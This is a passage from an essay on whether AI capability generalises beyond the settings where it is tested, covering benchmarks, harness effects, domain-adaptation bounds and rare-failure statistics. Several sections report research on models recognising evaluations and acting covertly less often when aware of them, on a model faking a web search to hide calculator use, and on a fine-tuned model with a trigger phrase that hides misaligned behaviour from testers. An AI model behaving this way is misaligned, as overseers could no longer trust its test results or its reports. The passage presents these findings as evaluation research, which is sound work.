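In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton makes a simpler case for the real world, saying that it must be far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. He objects to language models because their parameters never change in use. Javed doubts that simulated data can make up for this. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data to generate. When the interviewer replies that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed answers that their engineers had to keep correcting the simulators whenever they differed too much from the road.

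The formal results don't support Sutton's objection to fixed parameters, though. Kumar and colleagues define learning as any change in the agent's internal state, which could include notes or the text a language model is currently processing. By this definition, a model with frozen parameters learns when it reads a company's manual before starting work. Whether that is enough to master a niche depends on how much local detail the niche has and how well the model can use what it reads.

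In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that deep networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Both could be partly right if a fixed model covers what niches have in common and the learner acquires the rest after entering each one.

### Can mathematics describe an open environment?

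In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith conclude that no machine can reach even the level of an insect. They use the roboticist Rodney Brooks's modest standard of intelligence, which is the ability to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that every machine runs on a mathematical model, which engineers either write by hand or obtain by training. They say such models cannot capture the complex systems that make up the natural world, such as weather, animals and human societies, for three reasons. First, the variables of these systems change, as when a child learns to swim and can behave in new ways, whereas a model has a fixed set of variables. Second, the systems are *non-ergodic*, by which Landgrebe and Smith mean that observing them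 for longer does not reveal a stable law, so training data are never representative. Third, the systems follow different principles in different contexts. A self-driving car may meet a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball, a combination absent from its training data.

However, new things in the world don't necessarily add new variables to a machine's input. A camera with a million pixels always delivers a million values, and the birds and the child produce an unfamiliar combination of them. Researchers have to test whether a network handles that combination well, and the result depends on what the new case shares with familiar ones. A model can also be useful without capturing everything about a system. Nobody can predict where each child in a playground will run next, but a driver who knows how fast children run can choose a safe speed.

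Insects are also a problem for the argument. A honeybee has a fixed set of sense organs and about a million neurons, and it surely has no exact model of a meadow. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a bee is itself a complex system and doesn't work by mathematics. But if a bee can survive without exact predictions, intelligence by Brooks's standard does not require them.

Two of Landgrebe and Smith's testable claims have fared badly. They wrote that machines cannot learn to hold real conversations, because a trained model would soon show that it could not meet basic human expectations. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted for five minutes with a human and a language model and had to say which was which. They picked GPT-4.5, instructed to act like a particular kind of person, as the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith were also thinking of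 longer conversations, but this result is still far from what they led readers to expect. Their other example was driving in downtown San Francisco, where driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Their observation that trained models cope badly with cases that are rare or absent in the data has held up better, as the cyclone experiment showed.

### Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict

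Physics sets limits that no improvement in learning can remove. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that even a machine with unlimited intelligence would be unable to make many predictions. Weather forecasts, they note, become worse after about ten days than a guess from historical averages. If the error doubles at a steady rate,

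> how far ahead one can predict = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

If errors double every day, making measurements a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only ten days, and making them a million times as precise extends it by only 20. Measurements can't be perfect, because there is always some quantum uncertainty at the atomic scale. Chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects events we can see.

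Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. They warn that the statistics of some systems also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a machine to manipulate.

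Skilled action often needs much less than a long forecast. Suppose someone is balancing a broom on her hand, its tip is a millimetre off centre, and the error doubles every half second. Without correction, the error grows to about a metre in five seconds. But if she moves her hand every half second to bring it back to a millimetre, it never exceeds two. She can keep the broom upright without being able to predict where it would fall. Similarly, a poker player needs only the odds. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which succeeds at long sequences of goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each result. In many chaotic systems, such probabilities are still predictable.

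Chaos matters most when an action is irreversible and its important effects come much later. Even then, people may not be near the limit of what can be predicted. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) supports this with Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. But it also cites Tetlock's earlier study, in which experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. So there may be a lot of room to improve forecasts of events months away, but very little for events decades away.

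### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised, and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people invented chess, science and aircraft with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

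LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and defended the word "specialised" with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions that sort them into two classes. A complete description of the brain's connections would take at most about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can carry out at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these functions, a vanishingly small share.

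The calculation is correct but applies to every physical system, including a computer the size of a galaxy, so it doesn't distinguish a broad learner from a narrow one. Nearly all the functions it counts are random labellings that nobody would need to learn, whereas real data tend to be simple. Hassabis's appeal to computability has the opposite weakness of being too inclusive. Even Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. LeCun similarly says that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but would be hopelessly slow at most of it.

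The important question is therefore how quickly, and from how much data, a learner can master the niches that actually exist. LeCun's later position is close to this. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argues that developers should stop aiming for human-like generality and instead aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and at useful tasks that humans cannot do. A system that can learn so many specialities is general in roughly the sense Hassabis meant. The remaining practical question is whether one trained model should have all the skills at once or many models should each specialise.

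### Evidence from models in many fields

Results from 2025 favour the single model more than Hanson's essay suggests. General-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, and solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest. However, mathematics and programming are closely related, and software can often check answers in both, which makes training easier.

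OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers a wider range, with tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons. So one model can do good work in many professional niches. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and each task came with the necessary files and instructions. An employee would often have to find out which files matter and what the client wants. The test therefore measures how well a model performs once someone has supplied the local detail, which is only part of what Hanson's argument covers.

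Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found that a single general factor accounted for much of the correlation between scores, as it does in human intelligence testing. An earlier study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research institute Epoch AI found that general capability was again the main pattern in newer models' scores. The second pattern distinguished models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, that were relatively good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

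A general factor can appear even when skills share no common mechanism. Suppose there are 100 unrelated niches, and three models have learned 80, 50 and 20 of them because their developers had different budgets. On any test that draws on ten random niches, the models will score about 8, 5 and 2. One factor will explain nearly all the differences, even though learning one niche never helped with another. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to the general factor in human intelligence more than a century ago. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, but this would be expected whether larger models had a shared ability or had just learned more separate niches.

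Experiments that train a model in one niche and test it in another are more informative. Xi and colleagues found that their agents improved far more in the environments where they had trained than in others. Zeng and colleagues found that their agents coped better with unfamiliar environments after training in a larger number of environments. Both results suggest that niches have something in common, but that a learner has to learn much of its skill in each niche.

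Factor studies also show little about how evenly a model performs across tasks. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on one test and 10, 20 and 30 on another, the scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model is much worse at the second task. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and to make mistakes within their best areas that few people would make. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that no single number can measure it without arbitrary choices about which goals and environments count. A silly mistake is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. An excellent score on an intelligence test is equally weak evidence that the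 system can do other things, because researchers established the link between the test and those other abilities by studying people.

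## How far do test results carry over to settings that were not tested?

A test score depends partly on the setting in which the system was tested. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, illustrated this in *The Sciences of the Artificial* with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant angles up a steep dune to ease its climb, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path looks irregular and hard to describe, but Simon concluded that "its complexity is really a complexity in the surface of the beach". Another small creature with the same home might leave much the same track. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable* extends the comparison to language models, arguing that training repeats one simple step, guessing the next word and adjusting, and that the result is complex because the text is complex.

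Predicting where the ant will walk on another beach requires a map of that beach and knowledge of the ant's habits, which its track on the first beach only partly reveals. Suppose every dune on the first beach is gentler on its right side. An ant that always turns right and an ant that looks for the gentler slope would leave the same track there, but they would go different ways at the first dune that is gentler on the left.

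### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, its operator published scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, under two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

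| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model on the same games scored at best 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. In the first column, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points, so an evaluator who saw only that column would conclude that effort matters a great deal. With the other harness, the same change adds 0.6 points, partly because the scores are already close to 100%. The choice of harness therefore affects both the score and what an evaluator would infer about the model.

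The gap misled people. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Sol's score also depended on the harness, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates.

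ARC Prize now publishes both figures, because one compares models under identical conditions and the other measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A company that connects Astra to its own software is using a third harness, and neither figure measures how Astra performs in it.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

How much worse can a system do in a new setting than in its tests? Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns two-way decisions. Let S be the source of the test cases, T the source of the cases in use, and H the set of rules the learner can choose from. If e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the error rates of a rule h in the two settings, then for every rule in H

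> e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error in use is at most the error in testing plus two terms. The first, ½ d, measures how differently the two settings distribute their cases. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The second, λ, is the smallest combined error, e_S + e_T, that any single rule in H achieves.

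We can calculate these terms for the agent that had to choose between two buttons on web forms. Suppose H contains only two rules, "pick green" and "go by the wording". On site A, green is always right and the wording is wrong on 10% of forms, so the rules disagree on 10% of forms. On a new site with random colours, they disagree on 50%, so ½ d is the difference, 40 points. The wording rule errs on 10% of forms on each site, so λ is the sum, 20 points.

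| Rule | Error on site A | Bound for the new site | True error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick green | 0% | 0 + 40 + 20 = 60% | 50% |
| Go by the wording | 10% | 10 + 40 + 20 = 70% | 10% |

Both bounds are correct, but the rule that transfers perfectly gets the worse guarantee because its test error is higher. The two bounds differ only in test error, since the rest of each bound covers the worst case for the whole set of rules.

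To apply the bound, a developer has to estimate λ and the distance between settings. The developer can estimate the distance by running the rules on forms from the new site and counting disagreements, without knowing which button is correct. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new site, which may not exist before deployment.

### Models that tie in tests and differ in use

The two rules in the button example had different test scores, but different rules can also score equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's initial connections.

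Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. Because the marks help predict the diagnosis in the training data, retraining the network on those data would produce the same fault. With underspecification, the data don't favour the wrong rule over the right one, and two identically trained models can fail in different places.

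Their simplest case is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of

> β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started. Real epidemiologists get around this with outside knowledge, for instance measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

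The same thing happened with real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for a whole cluster. The researchers built 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure, each with a different choice of stand-ins, and fitted them to mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. All the formulas were about equally accurate on other British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. A formula's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The standard method of choosing stand-ins did slightly better than random choice among the British participants and no better among the others.

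More test cases from the original source cannot solve this, because the models really are equally good there. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a required behaviour directly. A stress test can compare performance across subgroups, change the source of the data, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. These tests can check only the requirements that someone has thought to specify.

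### Why more settings beat more runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times, 100 times in each of ten settings, and it succeeds in 80% of runs. Treating these as 1,000 independent observations gives a standard error, the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one, of 1.3 percentage points. But runs in the same setting tend to succeed or fail together. If r is the correlation between two runs in one setting, n the total number of runs and m the number per setting, then

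> equivalent number of independent runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Survey statisticians use this formula when they interview several people in each neighbourhood. With r = 0.2, the 1,000 runs give as much information as 1,000 / 20.8, or about 48, independent runs.

| Settings | Runs in each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | 5.8 points |
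| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

One run in each of a hundred settings gives a more accurate estimate of average success across all settings than ten thousand runs spread over ten settings. At r = 0.2 and 80% average success, a single setting's success rate typically differs from the average by about 18 percentage points. More runs in the same ten settings measure those ten rates more precisely, but the average of the ten is still typically 5.7 points from the average of all settings. Only testing in new settings reduces that error. Similarly, new training environments helped agents more than extra problems from a single environment.

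Evan Miller (2024) reported in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the standard error on popular language-model tests can more than triple when the calculation accounts for clusters of related questions, such as those about the same passage.

The formula assumes that the tested settings are a random sample of the settings where people will use the system. If an evaluator tests an agent in a thousand online shops, the 1.3 points apply to online shops but not to hospitals.

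### When the model can tell that it is a test

Every test could differ from real use by looking like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

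Recognising a test when asked is different from acting on that recognition. GPT-5.2's reasoning touched on how it was being overseen in 0.12% of conversations in real use, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of alignment tests, which check for scheming and for cheating on tasks. Williams and colleagues also report that such reasoning seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) report causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of an alignment test, and more often when they are unaware of it.

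A model that can recognise tests could follow either of two rules that differ only when the input looks like a test. By GPT-5.2's figures, those rules would disagree on at least 98.9% of test cases and on 5.4% of real ones. That puts the ½ d term in the domain-adaptation bound above 93 points, so even a perfect test score would guarantee almost nothing about performance in use. The bound describes a worst case, and most models presumably behave much the same in tests and in use most of the time. But recognisable tests cannot provide the evidence for that.

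### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove the difference between tests and real use by building tests from real conversations. They take recent conversations between users and the current model, delete the last reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The frequency of each kind is a forecast of its frequency after release, which the developer can later check. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these replayed conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it classed that way.

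OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied replay to several GPT-5-series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When the frequency of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Tests made of prompts that earlier models had handled badly were right in 7 of 13, about what guessing would achieve.

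A simpler rule, like the one-number flu rule, assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, replay beat this rule in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate overall on the measure chosen in advance. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about those categories, but nobody can identify them beforehand, and a rule that always predicts no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed.

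The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, so the software around the model mattered more than one would expect, as it did with ARC-AGI-3. Changes in what users asked could not explain the errors, because the rates were still wrong when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. They estimate that without the software differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

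This is encouraging for forecasters, because engineers can make the replay software more faithful but can't collect next year's conversations in advance. The main difficulty is replaying tool use, since an agent's actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. In a test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When they also gave that model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a judge could no longer tell the replays from real sessions.

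Even perfect replay would cover only the kinds of request people already make, and a new model may attract new uses. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so it would miss much of the behaviour that matters for safety.

### What does carry over

Some predictions hold up well across settings, most clearly those about average performance. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that, with enough training data, a model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore has about 16% less error, and developers can forecast a large model's average error from much smaller models. They can't tell from this trend which questions the larger model will get right.

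In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. They describe each question by its demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model follows written instructions to rate each demand from 0 to "5 or more". The tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, one would predict that a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability.

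They collected the answers of 15 language models to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and for each model trained an assessor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the question's demands. To score an assessor, take one question the model got right and one it got wrong, and see how often the assessor gave the first a higher chance. Guessing scores 0.5. The table compares it with assessors that work from the question's text:

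| Basis of the prediction | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, demand levels predict success no better than a fine-tuned language model does. They do better than other methods as the questions become less familiar, which suggests that they capture something the tasks share, while the other methods rely more on the wording of particular tests. Predictions from demand levels still become less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, mostly for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the loss to gaps in their collection, which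 has few questions hard enough that the best models fail them. They also included few tests of acting over many steps, so it is unknown whether the scales would predict the success of agents. These figures come from the preprint; the paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as those praising the enslavement of humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

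Training on code changed the models' answers to questions about philosophy, so behaviour in different settings must have something in common, and a bad result in one setting is evidence about the others. But Betley and colleagues also trained versions that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Those models gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and hardly ever without it, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have judged them well behaved, however many subjects the tests covered.

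### Errors that differ from run to run

All of this concerns how a model behaves on average in a setting. A single run can still go either way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error repeats when it attempts the same task again. They split the error into two parts:

> error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of its error comes from variance. The first model's next answer is easy to predict and the second's is not. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

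The researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or programming task. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were clearly less consistent, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. This does not prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model may also reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong.

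Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In one family of models, errors became more coherent with size on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error (bias² plus variance) that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both kinds of error fall. If a larger model cuts bias² from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

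Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that their tasks had clear right answers, and that bias could come to dominate a model's errors if developers train it towards a badly chosen objective. The models they tested are also well behind current ones.

The result limits forecasts of single runs more than forecasts of rates. Replay, for example, could estimate how often a misbehaviour occurs without predicting which conversation would contain it. Averaging also helps the user directly. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried. An agent editing a company's only copy of a database can't average several attempts, because the first attempt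 changes the database for the second.

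## How can rare behaviour be predicted before deployment?

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses will probably not appear in a test of 1,000. But a clean test still limits how common the behaviour can be. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each use, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

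because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance.

A thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish the two. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer needs three million clean tests. If one of n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and reaching one in a million takes 4.7 million tests.

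All this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Clustered runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass every test and still fail in use.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars by treating each mile as a test. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

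Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more miles. RAND estimates five billion for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, and chance alone typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, because the rule of three doesn't use that approximation.

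Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. Since then, driverless taxis have accumulated the miles in service. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Six months later, Waymo put the total at 271.3 million. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are approximate, worked out from the differences it published:

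| Crashes involving | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Although Waymo analysed its own record, it published the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to make a statistically meaningful comparison. Its 271.3 million miles are almost exactly what the rule of three requires, but the rule cannot be applied without a count of deaths. The comparison also leaves out freeways and snow, and the miles come from many versions of the software, so they are not repeated tests of one driver.

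Waymo's cars still failed in unusual situations. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into a creek. The software slowed the cars at possible floods but did not necessarily stop them, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 because the software had repeatedly missed ramp closures and construction zones on freeways, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports.

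A car can have these failures and still perform very well on average. If it meets a dangerous flood once in ten million miles, it can mishandle every flood and its crash rate will barely change. Cars that share software also share its mistakes, so they can fail at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in traffic at once because they were waiting for staff to confirm how to cross junctions without working signals. A risk estimate that treated each car as an independent test would have underestimated the chance of so many stopping together.

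### Testing dangerous cases more often

Most of those 275 million miles would be uneventful. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call this the "curse of rarity" and consider it the root of the safety problem for driverless cars. Ordinary driving data contain few dangerous events, and those few differ from one another because driving environments are high-dimensional, meaning that it takes many variables to describe the positions and movements of everyone on the road. These events resemble the rare kinds of case in a long tail that slow a learner down.

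In a simulator, testers can choose which cases to run. *Importance sampling* means running dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for this with weights:

> weight of a case = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 1,000. The car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases and never crashes otherwise, so the true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 trips. Testers can simulate only 10,000 trips.

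| | Trips as they occur | Half the trips with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a pedestrian | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.1 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Estimated crash rate | usually zero | 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000 |

Ordinary sampling has a 90% chance of producing no crashes. Importance sampling gives an estimate with a standard error of about 14%, which ordinary sampling would need five million trips to match.

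Testers rarely know in advance which cases are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) therefore replaces pass-or-fail results with a continuous measure, the shortest time to collision during a simulated trip, and estimates how often this time falls below a safety threshold in normal traffic. Testers can then use near misses to guide the search for crashes. They also don't need to define correct driving, which is hard because a car might have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

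The weights correct only for how often the simulator produces each kind of case, so they can't correct for a kind it never produces. Suppose the car encounters a flooded road on one real trip in 10,000 and crashes on 20% of those trips. Floods then add 2 crashes per 100,000 trips, raising the true rate from 1 to 3 in 100,000. If the simulator has no floods, the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000. More simulated trips would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. Leaving out a kind of case can only make the estimate too low, because any crashes in those cases go uncounted.

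Errors in the assumed frequencies matter too. If pedestrians actually step out on one trip in 200, the estimate of their contribution is five times too low. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out that traffic recordings often contain only typical behaviour, so they generate rarer behaviour from a theory of how people with limited attention and knowledge make decisions. This can supply cases that nobody recorded, but the estimated frequencies are then only as accurate as the theory.

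### Forecasting from near misses in language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a question 9,999 times and give a harmful answer the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the small probabilities of such answers to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

Researchers begin with a sample of queries from the distribution they want to forecast, and estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate this by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, they can calculate it directly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

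Next they convert each probability p into a score:

> score = −ln(−ln p)

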